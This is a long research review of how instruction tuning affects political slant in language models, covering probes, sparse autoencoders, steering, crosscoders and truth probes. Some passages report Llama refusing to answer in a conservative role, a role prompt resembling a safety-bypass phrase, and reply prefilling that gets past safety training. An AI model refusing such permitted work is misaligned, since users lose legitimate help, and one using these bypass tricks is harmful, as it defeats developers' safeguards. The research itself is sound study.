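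Tam notes that the base model's scores seem to match the slant of its completions, but warns in a footnote against reading partisan meaning into them. *The Neutral Mask* doesn't include a second probe trained on the base model's activations for the same tweets. If such a probe separated the parties about as well as the first and pointed in nearly the same direction, that would be good evidence that tuning had left the partisan direction in place. The base model probably does represent partisanship, given how partisan its completions are. The overlap between the best heads of Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna also suggests that it does.

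The format of the prompts could also have narrowed the scores. The paper doesn't state which token Tam recorded, or whether the instruct model received the prompts as chat messages. The instruct model's answers suggest that it did, because it responded to "Medicare for All would" with a new sentence beginning "Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform". Llama's chat format puts the same formatting tokens after every message. If Tam recorded the last of those tokens in the instruct model and the last word of the prompt in the base model, the instruct model's activations would resemble one another whatever the topic. That could narrow the scores and reduce the number of active features without any change to how the model represents partisanship. Running both models in both formats would show how much of the effect remains when the format is the same.

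### Five silent features

Tam also checked the five features in which she had recognised political content, such as attacks on Biden or progressive advocacy. They fired occasionally in the base model, and Tam mentions seven cases, six of them from the social justice feature. In the instruct model, none fired on any of the 84 prompts. Of the 20 features that best separated the parties' tweets, only one was active in the instruct model.

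Tam stresses that the five features were at zero, not just weaker. But the dictionary allows only 64 features per activation, so a feature that tuning weakened slightly could drop to 65th place and be recorded as exactly zero. Most features in this dictionary are also inactive most of the time, and five average ones would together fire about 0.8 times over 84 prompts. The values before the cut-off would show whether the five features had disappeared or only fallen below the threshold.

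The features can't have disappeared from the instruct model altogether, because Tam found them by running tweets through that same model. They activate when the model recognises a partisan view in text it reads. The 84 prompts show at most that they are inactive, or nearly so, when the model is prompted to voice one with an unfinished sentence.

### Why balanced text scored as Republican

Almost all of the instruct model's scores were on the Republican side of zero, although its text was balanced. In the breakdown described earlier, the autoencoder's constant accounts for 68 per cent of the mean score of 0.169. Most of the rest comes from feature 32143, the one for formal, numbered text, and the remainder is a small error term. Tam concludes that the offset isn't a political stance, and her breakdown supports this.

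The breakdown doesn't fully explain what tuning changed. The constant is the same for any text in either model, so the 0.068 rise in the mean from the base model to the instruct model must come from the features and the error term. By Tam's figures, feature 32143 adds about 0.03 to each prompt's score, which is at most half of the rise.

The paper's numbers imply two different values for this feature's contribution. The stated alignment with the partisan direction is 0.027, which gives the 0.03 when multiplied by the feature's average activation of 1.2. But in the steering experiment, a push of length 6 along the feature moved the score by 0.44, which implies an alignment of 0.44/6, or about 0.073, and a contribution of 0.088. That is more than twice the total for all the features and more than the whole rise between the models.

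Part of the gap may come from scale. A push of length 6 along the partisan direction moved the score by 12, so the direction must have had length 2 in that experiment. Scaling it to length 1 lowers 0.073 to 0.037, still above 0.027. The rest could come from the length of the feature's own direction, which Tam set to 1 for steering but perhaps not for the breakdown. The register feature pushes the score towards the Republican side under any of these values, but its exact share, which Tam gives as 79.4 per cent of the features' contribution, is much less certain.

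### Whether tuning cuts the link to the output

Tam then steered both models by adding single features to the layer 18 activations at strengths of −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6. She used the features for attacks on Biden and for progressive advocacy, three features for register and, as a control, the full partisan direction. With 12 prompts, this produced 360 texts per model.

In the published examples, steering shifted the base model's stance but not the instruct model's. When steered along the feature for attacks on Biden, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the instruct model explained what they are designed to do. When Tam steered towards progressive advocacy, the base model called the programmes "a moral imperative" and, on abortion, criticised the ban on federal funding. The instruct model again wrote balanced text, with a slight change in framing.

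The comparison with unsteered text weakens these examples. Without steering, the base model already called abortion access "a right, not a privilege" and the diversity programmes "not only a good idea". Steering it in a progressive direction therefore changed its position very little, and only the diversity example with the Biden feature shows a clear reversal. Tam reports that the pattern held across the prompts but gives no count, and nobody rated the texts blind.

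She also points out that the push moved the partisan score by the same amount in both models, and takes this as a sign that the instruct model's representations still respond to steering. Simple arithmetic guarantees the match. If h is the activation, ω the partisan direction and d the feature's direction, the new score is

(h + αd) · ω = h · ω + α(d · ω)

and the added part, α(d · ω), doesn't depend on the model at all. Adding αd to a list of random numbers would move the score just as far. An informative test would measure the partisan score some layers later, after each model had processed the changed activation.

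The strongest evidence that the link was not severed comes from Tam's companion paper, where steering the same instruct model at the same layer produced opposite positions on Medicare for All and the minimum wage. The results may differ because the steering did. At equal strength, the Biden feature moves the partisan score only about an eighth as far as the full direction does, so the instruct model's positions may change only under stronger steering. Tam included the full direction in the new experiment, but the published examples don't show what either model wrote when steered with it.

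The format of the prompts may matter too. In the companion paper, the instruct model continued Tam's sentences, often in the style of a news article. In *The Neutral Mask*, it answered them as an assistant. Applying equally strong steering in both formats could show whether tuning protects the model in general or only when it replies to a user.

Tuned models also write partisan text without any steering. When Kozlowski and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in one sentence to respond as a conservative Republican, its answers changed. This could hardly happen if tuning had cut every route from the model's political knowledge to its output. Tuning is better described as changing when the model uses that knowledge. The base model continues a sentence as its likely author would, while the instruct model answers as an assistant unless asked to take on another role. Tam's view fits much of this,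 since she calls the neutrality a fragile mask over intact structure, but her claim that tuning "severs" the causal pathway is too strong.

Weak evidence points to a partial disconnection in other models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered 14 models, both base and instruct, from respect for authority towards care for others and checked whether their answers on other questionnaires shifted as expected. Answers to a question about political ideology shifted as predicted in only four models, three of which were base models. None of the four Llama 3.1 models in the study shifted as predicted on this question. The researchers suggest that tuning suppresses statements about the model's own politics, but they note that a single question is a noisy measure.

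Tam sees a parallel with research on toxicity and safety, where tuning bypassed unwanted abilities without removing them. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews similar studies of social bias, in which tuned models showed little prejudice when a prompt mentioned race openly but substantial bias when it signalled race through African American English. These parallels make it plausible that tuning also disconnects partisan representations without removing them, although none of this work tested a partisan direction.

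### Whether tuning makes models neutral or moves them left

Tam's instruct model gave balanced answers to unfinished sentences, but studies that require models to choose an answer usually find that tuning moves them to the left. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the same survey questions to the base and instruct versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. All three instruct models scored about −2.75 on a scale where the average strong Democrat scored −3.06 in 2022. Tuning moved Qwen 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 2.9, and Llama, whose base version already leaned liberal, 1.0.

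The base models scored near the centre because their near-even mix of conservative and liberal answers averaged out, not because they were neutral on each question. The tuned versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. The base models' mixed answers fit the behaviour of Tam's base model, which argued for one side on one prompt and for the other on the next.

*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found that base models scored close to zero on its measure of political bias and that tuned models scored to their left. Changing the text placed before the questions couldn't move the tuned models to the other side of the spectrum.

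Part of the disagreement with Tam comes from which answers the format allows. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) gave models posts by politicians and let them support, oppose, stay neutral or answer "not sure". In the same pair of Llama 3.1 8B models that Tam tested, the base model never chose neutral and the instruct model chose it 11.4 per cent of the time. Tuning raised the share from 3.1 to 22.1 per cent in Gemma 3 12B and from 5.1 to 16.2 per cent in Qwen 2.5 14B. The tuned models chose neutral more often, but the tuned Llama still gave another answer on almost nine posts in ten. Its balance on Tam's prompts therefore seems to come more from how it writes explanations than from a general refusal to take sides.

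Comparisons like these require usable answers from a base model, which are hard to get. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that base versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo didn't answer "yes" or "no" when just asked a question, so the researchers put example answers in the prompt. With this method, tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions but reversed the models' lean on a few, including stay-at-home parenting in both the 8B and 70B versions of Llama.

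### Where the lean and the neutral manner come from

If the lean already exists in the base model, tuning may only strengthen it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* on OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers also released the training data and versions of the model from several stages of tuning. They used 239 statements from European voting advice websites, each in 72 versions, and sampled 30 answers to every version. They averaged the answers on each policy issue to get a stance from −1 (steady opposition) to 1 (steady support).

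The model leaned the same way at every stage, towards the left on most of the eight issues, and only the strength of the lean changed. On two issues, the base model's stance was too weak to be statistically significant. This pattern is the best evidence that tuning amplifies an existing lean. It doesn't necessarily conflict with Aldahoul and colleagues' finding that base models are near the centre, because a base model that answers inconsistently can have a slight lean and still score close to the centre.

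Ceron and colleagues also had two language models classify samples of the training documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in the main pre-training data, 6.3 to 1 in the example answers for the first stage of tuning, and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data for DPO. Few documents in any of these datasets were political.

Across the eight issues, the stances in the data correlated with the model's stances at 0.91 to 0.96, depending on the stage. These correlations are weak evidence that the data influenced the model, because the researchers named some issues so that support is left-wing, such as expanding the welfare state, and others so that support is right-wing, such as restricting migration. Any dataset and model that both lean left will correlate strongly, even if the data had no influence. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association, not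 proof of cause.

Experiments that vary the training data give stronger evidence of cause. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 on two sets of example answers and tracked their stances on 550 questions during training. One set, WildChat, contains real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot that tended to give neutral answers or refuse. The other, Alpaca, contains machine-written tasks and answers.

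Instruction tuning on WildChat raised the 3B Llama's probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, and that probability was close to its peak after only 9 per cent of the training steps. Tuning the same base model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral stance by just 0.01 and that of a supportive stance by 0.15.

Later preference training usually changed the model's stances less, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets taking similar positions. In one setting, though, it raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. When the researchers built preference data in which the two answers clearly differed in values, this training could reshape the model's stances.

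These results suggest that Llama 3.1's balanced manner probably came more from the example answers it was trained on than from DPO, but Tam compared only the base model with the finished one. OLMo 3 would be a good model for repeating her experiment, because a researcher could train a partisan probe at each stage and see when the scores narrow.

### Comparing two models with one dictionary

Tam's autoencoder learned its features only from the instruct model, so it has no entry for any partisan feature that tuning deleted from the base model. Her finding that the partisan structure survives tuning is therefore partly a result of the method.

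A crosscoder avoids this problem. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, with a single list of feature values but two directions for each feature, one for rebuilding each model's activation. If a feature is useful only for the tuned model, its direction for the base model should shrink to length zero. Minder and Dumas (2025), in *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders*, compare the two lengths with

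Δ = ½ × [(‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖) + 1]

A feature that only the chat model uses has Δ = 1, and one that only the base model uses has Δ = 0. A feature with length 1.0 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model has Δ = 0.55 and counts as shared.

Minder and Dumas found that the standard crosscoder often labelled features as new when they weren't. Its L1 penalty can push the base model's direction for a feature to zero if that model uses the feature only weakly. The crosscoder can also split one concept into two features, one for each model, if the models use it on partly different texts. Replacing the penalty with a TopK-like rule that keeps only the largest values across a batch of texts removed most of these errors.

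Minder and Dumas tested the method on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The features that tuning had genuinely added concerned refusing requests, spotting false information, personal questions to the model, and the formatting tokens of a chat. None of the features they highlight is about politics. This fits the idea that tuning mainly teaches a model how to behave in a conversation, though Gemma 2 2B is a small model and they weren't looking for partisan features.

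Newer crosscoders can handle harder comparisons. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the models. It recovered the effects of narrow extra training in all ten test models, including one whose training involved abortion in Kansas. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models from different developers, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Each crosscoder was trained on 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chats, about 500 times the number of tweets used to train Tam's dictionary.

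A crosscoder trained this way on Llama's base and instruct versions, with political text in its training data, could find partisan features that only the base model has. If it found many, tuning would have deleted some of the partisan structure after all.

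## What it means for a political slant to be shallow or deep

Instruction tuning seems to change when a model uses its partisan knowledge more than whether it has that knowledge. Many people would call a slant shallow if tuning added it and deep if the model picked it up earlier. Researchers also use "deep" for other properties, and a slant can have some of these without the others.

| Sense of "deep" | What would show it |
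|---|---|
| Early | The base model already leans the same way before instruction tuning |
| Internal | Activations in the middle layers predict the model's own stance, and changing them changes it |
| Consistent | The model takes the same side across issues, wordings and languages |
| Durable | Prompts and small amounts of further training don't move the slant |
| Far-reaching | The slant affects work that isn't openly political, such as travel advice |

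Knowing what both sides of an issue think doesn't determine which side a model takes by default, and Mistral-7B seems to be an example. Kim and colleagues' probes found detailed partisan knowledge in its middle layers, but when Alali and colleagues gave a version of the same model three paraphrases of each question, it contradicted itself on 11 of 24 issues. The comparison is loose because most of those issues were not American.

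Conversely, a program that prints "I support gun control" whatever anyone types would be perfectly consistent, and no prompt could change its answer, but it would contain no knowledge of politics.

### Kabir and colleagues' "ideological depth"

*Beyond the Surface* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) proposed a way to measure depth. The June 2026 version, retitled *When Models Refuse*, divides depth into how well a model follows political instructions without failing and how rich a set of political features a sparse autoencoder finds in it.

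One study compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 126 political questions with two possible answers, covering 12 topics. Each model answered in its default role, as a liberal and as a conservative. In each role it saw the question with no argument, a liberal argument or a conservative one, for nine conditions in total. Both models followed the role more than the arguments, and both were steadier as liberals than in their default role. Gemma could answer as either a liberal or a conservative, but Llama often refused when told to be a conservative, mostly on disputed social topics.

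Steering gave a similar result. Across the layers they tried, Kabir and colleagues could move Gemma's probability of a liberal answer between 45 and nearly 100 per cent, but Llama's only between 80 and 96 per cent. Stronger conservative steering made Llama refuse more often, while Gemma gave more conservative answers.

For the second measure, they ran the questions through published dictionaries of about 131,000 features for each model. On average, 7.3 times as many features fired on a question in Gemma as in Llama. Kabir and colleagues call these political features, but the count includes every feature that fired, whatever it responds to. Their other counts give smaller ratios:

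| What Kabir and colleagues counted | Gemma | Llama | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features that fired on any of the 126 questions | 18,458 | 4,412 | 4.2 |
| Features that fired more often on one side's answers | 368 | 157 | 2.3 |
| Features that fired more strongly on one side's answers | 334 | 167 | 2.0 |

The middle and bottom rows come closest to counting political features, and Gemma has about twice as many in those rows. Even that gap may partly reflect differences between the dictionaries. Two dictionaries of equal size can differ in how many features can be active at once, as Tam's choice of 64 shows. The Llama dictionary also came from the base model, so it may describe the instruct model's activations less well.

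A count of features also doesn't show how much they affect the model's output. Kabir and colleagues measured how far each selected feature changed the model's next-word prediction after the words "In my opinion,". At least three quarters of the Gemma features had almost no effect. The average effect was about seven times larger in Llama than in Gemma, although Gemma had the strongest single feature.

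In another test, GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of the features that fired on a question and had to name the question's topic. It usually succeeded with Gemma's features and almost always failed with Llama's. This is better evidence that Gemma's features are richer, or at least better described. But the test only concerns topics, and a model can recognise a question about tax policy without leaning either way.

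The paper's claim about depth changed between versions. The August 2025 abstract treated resistance to steering as a sign of a more entrenched ideology and associated it with more distinct political features. The results showed the opposite, since Gemma was easier to steer and had more features. The later definition fits those results because it counts the ability to switch sides as part of depth.

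The ablation claim also changed between versions. The August 2025 abstract reported that removing a core political feature from a deep model shifted its reasoning consistently across related topics, while the same change made a shallow model refuse more. In the June 2026 version, removing 71 political features from Gemma, the deep model, made it refuse more. Kabir and colleagues take this as evidence that a model refuses when it has too few political features.

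Both of their measures concern what a model knows and which views it can express. They only partly address the internal sense of depth, because a model can have knowledge of conservatism in its middle layers without having a conservative slant. They also score durability backwards, since a model that changes sides whenever a user asks is rated as deep even though its own slant is easy to change.

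### Whether refusals show a missing capability

Kabir and colleagues argue that Llama refuses because it lacks the political concepts it needs, not because of a principled guardrail. If they are right, a refusal is weak evidence of the model's own politics, and developers are mistaken to treat refusals as a sign of safety.

Other experiments on the same Llama model make it unlikely that it lacks political concepts in general. Tam's probe separated the parties' tweets well from layer 14 onwards, and layer 14 is where Kabir and colleagues steered. Gurgurov and colleagues steered the model's English answers to the right without losing any of them, and Kozlowski and colleagues moved its answers to the right with a single instruction.

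The pattern of refusals also looks like a result of safety training. Llama refused mostly in the conservative role and mostly on disputed social topics, where developers have the most reason to train caution. A narrower argument, that Llama knows liberal positions better than conservative ones, could still hold. But the refusals must come from instruction tuning, because a base model continues the text. Bhatia and colleagues' results fit this, since the same base model became more or less neutral depending on its example answers.

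The wording of the instructions may have contributed. Both role prompts begin "You are no longer an AI language model", which resembles attempts to get around a model's safety rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because the liberal prompt led to fewer refusals.

The ablation is the best evidence for the capability reading, but Kabir and colleagues report no control in which they removed 71 equally active features unrelated to politics. Any damage of that size might make Gemma refuse more. Even with a control, the result would have a second explanation. Some of the 71 features might mark a request as ordinary political discussion, and without them Gemma might treat the request as harmful. A guardrail would then be causing the refusals, even though the model still had the information about what conservatives think.

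A simple way to test whether a model lacks political concepts or is held back by a guardrail is to write the start of its answer. Xiangyu Qi and others found in 2024 that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so a model whose reply begins with a few words of compliance often goes on to comply. If Llama's answer already began "As a conservative, I believe", Llama should continue well if only a guardrail was holding it back, and badly if it lacked the concepts. Qi's finding is also some evidence that a chat model's neutral manner is shallow in the sense of not being durable, though the finding concerned harmful requests, not political ones.

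### Consistency across wordings, languages and issues

In Alali and colleagues' tests, changing the language of the prompt was the most effective way to change a model's stance, working in 30 of 126 model-issue pairs (24 per cent). A brief opposing argument changed the stance in 21 per cent of pairs, and reversing the question did so in 12.5 per cent. For seven disputes between countries with different languages, the researchers asked in both languages, and the stance reversed in 36.7 per cent of cases. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece's claim to the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Türkiye's when asked in Turkish.

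Alali and colleagues suspect that the training text in each language mostly gives the account of the side that speaks it. If so, the model learns both answers in pre-training, and a stance learned that early can still differ between languages.

These figures probably overstate the inconsistency. Each model answered each wording only once, at a setting that makes answers vary, so some answers would have changed even if the wording had stayed the same. Reversing a question also doesn't always reverse the stance. A model that says the Palestinians are entitled to their land, and then says the same of the Israelis, hasn't contradicted itself. Across the different wordings, no model changed its stance on whether the Palestinians are oppressed, or on whether four Arab states were justified in blockading Qatar.

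Aldahoul and colleagues measured consistency across issues. They coded each of a model's 46 answers on American policy as 1 if conservative and −1 if liberal, and computed the variance. If a share p of the answers is on one side, the variance is

4p(1 − p)

which is 0 for a model that always takes the same side and 1 for an even split. The models averaged 0.60, which corresponds to about 82 per cent of answers on one side. Strong partisans among the voters averaged 0.61, and the median voter scored 0.79, or about 73 per cent on one side.

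This consistency disappeared when the models ruled on Supreme Court cases. The researchers coded whether a model sided with the Republican-appointed or the Democratic-appointed justices, and the median variance was 0.99, close to an even split. They point out that the text of a case rarely makes clear which side is liberal. The models' consistency on policy questions may therefore depend on recognising the liberal answer. But many Supreme Court decisions are unanimous or nearly so, and a consistent ideology wouldn't predict much about those.

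The lean carries over from surveys to ordinary conversation in a weaker form. Aldahoul and colleagues gave five newer models 1,019 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT, and three other models classified each answer as liberal, conservative or neutral. Between 64 and 80 per cent of the answers were neutral. Every model gave more liberal answers than conservative ones, and the gap ranged from 7.1 percentage points of all answers for Grok 4.1 Fast to 23.5 for Mistral Large 3. The classifying models agreed with one another only modestly (a kappa of 0.38) and may lean left themselves, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

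### Whether models have coherent preferences

The most ambitious claim for depth is that large models have something like a system of values. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gave 23 models many forced choices between states of the world and tested whether their choices were transitive, meaning that a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The largest models violated transitivity in fewer than 1 per cent of the tests. A single utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

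Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that a utility function can fit a fixed set of choices even if the model lacks coherent values. Their test varies one feature of an option by degrees. To take an invented political example, a model that would rather cut child poverty by 10 per cent than build a new motorway should also prefer a 30 per cent cut to the motorway.

They built 100 such ladders with seven steps each, starting from statements in *Utility Engineering*, and compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passes a comparison if it never chooses a better step less often than a worse one. These are the shares of comparisons that three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed:

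| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Coherence didn't rise steadily with model size, and letting a model reason before answering increased coherence more than making the model bigger. Part of the coherence may therefore come from the model working out a position as it answers rather than from stored values.

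The test is strict because one small dip across the seven steps counts as a failure. A model that ordered the seven steps at random, with no ties, would pass about once in 5,040 comparisons, so even a 25 per cent pass rate is far above chance. But the test can also be too easy. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would choose every step exactly half the time and pass every comparison.

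Both studies concern depth in the sense of consistency, and they mostly cover matters other than party politics. Forced choices also can't show whether the preferences belong to the model or to the role it is playing. When Gilg and colleagues read preferences from activations, the readings changed with the character the model was playing.

### How far a little training moves a slant

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* tested durability by training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on small sets of questions and answers. One set had 200 questions about economics, answered in dry academic prose from a right-leaning or left-leaning position. Another language model then scored the trained models' answers on other subjects.

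Training on right-leaning economics moved the model's answers rightward on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning economics moved them leftward. The shifts averaged 0.19 and 0.17 on the judge's scale across ten political dimensions. Training on fifty answers to workplace questions, which explained individual problems in terms of systems and structures, moved the model 0.15 to the left. Even balanced economics answers moved it slightly to the right, so some of the rightward shift may come from the subject itself.

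The pattern held when the models chose between two fixed answers with no judge involved, but it was small on an outside survey benchmark. There, GPT-4.1's left lean of 0.05 fell to 0.01 after right-leaning training and rose to 0.07 after left-leaning training. In Gemma 3 12B, the average shifts were 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

The slant isn't durable, since 200 examples can shift it. But the results suggest that it is consistent, because the examples concerned only economics and the shift could reach criminal justice only if the model connects the two subjects.

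Prompting shifted the model less than training did. Putting five of the training examples in the prompt reproduced most of the shift on economics, but the right-leaning examples had little effect on other subjects. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary assistant data into the training weakened its effect. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still differed from the original on all ten dimensions, while the right-leaning model differed on only two.

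This kind of spread doesn't always have a political direction. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained two copies of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, each on about 100 answers to a question about its favourite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from the American South, and the other learned to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

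Both copies changed in much the same way. On eight of nine political questions, the original model had put more than 95 per cent of its probability on a single score from 0 to 9. The trained copies spread theirs more widely. They supported the right to bear arms more than the original did, but they also supported abortion more, and they sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9. When asked to explain the 1, the Southern copy said in one reply that it didn't support gay marriage and in another that it should have answered 9.

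Terry suggests that the copies may simply have learned to express opinions, whereas the original says that as an AI it has none, or that they may have become less coherent. Either way, the original's steady answers were not durable, but the answers that replaced them were closer to noise than to a new ideology. The results probably differ from those of the economics experiment because two hundred argued answers about markets contain far more political information than a list of teams.

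*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* identifies a possible route by which training on one political topic shifts a model's stance on others. It separates neurons that affect stance on every topic from neurons tied to a single topic, and training on one topic adjusts both kinds. Freezing the general neurons during training reduced the spread to other topics by 20 per cent. This is evidence for a shared political component inside the models, which bears on the internal sense of depth, but most of the spread seems to happen by other routes.

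There is less evidence about depth in the far-reaching sense. The economics training also shifted GPT-4.1's answers about holiday planning and food, but barely changed its answers to questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Tam's pushes changed which cities Llama recommended to someone who wanted to move. Researchers had altered the model in both cases, so these experiments show that a strengthened slant can affect everyday advice, but not how much the ordinary slant of an unmodified chat model does.

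## Truth probes and partisan agreement

A political slant would be far-reaching if it affected which statements a model represents as true. Some researchers train truth probes, which use a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, much as Kim and colleagues looked for ideology in activations. They do this partly to catch models that state falsehoods despite having the correct information. A high score on a partisan claim could mean that the claim is true, or only that one side agrees with it.

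### How researchers train a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on Llama 2 models using simple statements that nobody disputes, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They recorded the residual stream at the full stop that ends each statement. Write μ₁ for the average activation over the true statements, μ₀ for the average over the false ones, and x for the activation of a new statement. Then

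θ = μ₁ − μ₀

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ · x))

This is the mean-difference method that did poorly on Tam's tweets. Here it classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression did, and changing activations along its direction had more effect on the models' outputs.

A truth probe could succeed by detecting how probable a text is, since models learn from writing in which people mostly say true things about cities. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the truth of a city statement correlated at 0.85 with the probability the model gave it. Marks and Tegmark therefore added negated statements, for which the correlation was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that makes the sentence false. A probe that detected only probability would fail on one of the two sets.

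Negation can cause probes to fail in another way. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Probes trained on plain city statements were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they misclassified nearly every negated statement, scoring true ones as false. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. For statements that required counting or arithmetic, probes could detect truth only in later layers, and less accurately. This is a reason for caution in applying probes to political claims, which are rarely as simple as statements about where a city is.

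Training a truth probe on undisputed facts creates a different problem, because liberals and conservatives agree on them. Both accept that Paris is in France, so the labels "true", "a liberal would agree" and "a conservative would agree" are identical for every training example. A direction that tracked any of the three would do equally well on held-out undisputed facts, so telling them apart requires contested claims. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, and it lists as a limitation that the probes may measure something other than truth.

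### Probes that find someone's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a method for finding truth can find a character's opinion instead. They tested contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and others had designed to work without true or false labels. The method pairs each question with the answer "yes" and the answer "no", and trains a probe to minimise

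[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first part of the loss is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero if the probe is certain of one answer. Burns and others reasoned that few things in a model besides knowledge would meet both conditions. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet them. Suppose the question is whether tax cuts pay for themselves. A probe that detects what a Republican senator would answer might give p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0, a probe that detects what a Democratic senator would answer might give the reverse, and both would have a loss of zero.

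In one experiment, a 70-billion-parameter model was given film reviews, each followed by a randomly chosen statement of whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive. Contrast-consistent search and two other methods that use no labels then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive.

In a more political version of the prompt, Alice always gives the wrong answer about texts on companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search predicted her wrong answers on those texts, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The other two methods still mostly found the right answers.

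Farquhar and colleagues expect a model that predicts internet text to benefit from representing the beliefs of different political groups, so a truth probe could pick up any of many such opinions. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation of the film result, that the probes detected whether the word in Alice's sentence matched the word in the answer. Probes trained on true and false labels worked well in all their experiments. But labels don't remove the problem for politics, because a probe trained on facts that everyone accepts could still learn a group's beliefs instead of truth.

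### Scores that change with the context

A truth probe's score also depends on the text that comes before a statement. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured this on science questions. They placed related facts before a proposed answer, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere before an answer about its shortest day. In Llama 2 7B, a logistic probe gave answers an average probability of 0.50 without these facts. With them, the average rose to 0.78 for answers the facts supported and fell to 0.24 for answers they contradicted.

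A probe should respond to evidence that way, but when the researchers replaced the facts with unrelated sentences or random characters, the probabilities moved by about as much. Probes trained on examples that already included relevant facts were roughly half as sensitive to this irrelevant text. In the later layers of another model, OLMo, the instruction-tuned version seemed more likely than the base version to treat earlier assertions as true. So a user who states a partisan premise might raise the probe's score for the conclusion, regardless of the evidence for either.

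Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a conversation can reverse a probe's readings. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied each answer in turn, and trained a probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and to answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. After a few exchanges, the false answers scored higher on the probe than the true ones. The probe's direction had apparently tracked the answer that suited the conversation, which is normally the factual one.

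The researchers trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day examples, so it had to separate facts from behaviour. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot starts describing the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. The probe's scores for basic science questions held roughly steady, but its scores for questions about chakras reversed. The model's own answers followed a similar pattern, with accuracy falling only from 99 to 95 per cent on general questions but from 77.8 per cent to zero on questions about chakras.

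The probe's scores also reversed in a conversation about whether the model is conscious. That result is harder to interpret because people dispute the answer the researchers counted as factual. When the model played both sides of an argument about consciousness, the scores swung back and forth as it switched roles. A science-fiction story had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is playing, not a change in what it knows.

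There were only a few conversations, and none was about politics. The change was also weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one. Still, a long conversation in which a chatbot has been agreeing with a committed partisan resembles the chakra conversation more than the science-fiction story. A probe that worked at the start of such a conversation might later give misleading readings on the claims under discussion.

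### Three kinds of contested claim

What counts as an error by a truth probe depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | What a good truth probe would do |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that has become partisan | "Human activity is the main cause of recent global warming" | Score it like any other fact |
| A value claim | "Marriage should only be between a man and a woman" | Score it about the same as its opposite |
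| A claim on which the evidence is mixed | "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment" | Give it a middling score |

A probe that scores the claim about warming as true isn't showing bias, even though more liberals than conservatives accept that claim. Some philosophers think that moral claims can be true or false, but no researcher could label the marriage claim in a way that both sides would accept. A linear probe returns a number for any input, so its score for the marriage claim would look as meaningful as its score for the claim about Paris. Studies of the minimum wage conflict, and the answer may depend on the size of the increase, so a confident score in either direction would be suspicious.

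### Reward models that prefer left-leaning statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, raised the possibility that training for truth could produce a political lean. They studied reward models, which score answers numerically. Developers use these scores during instruction tuning to push a chat model towards high-scoring answers.

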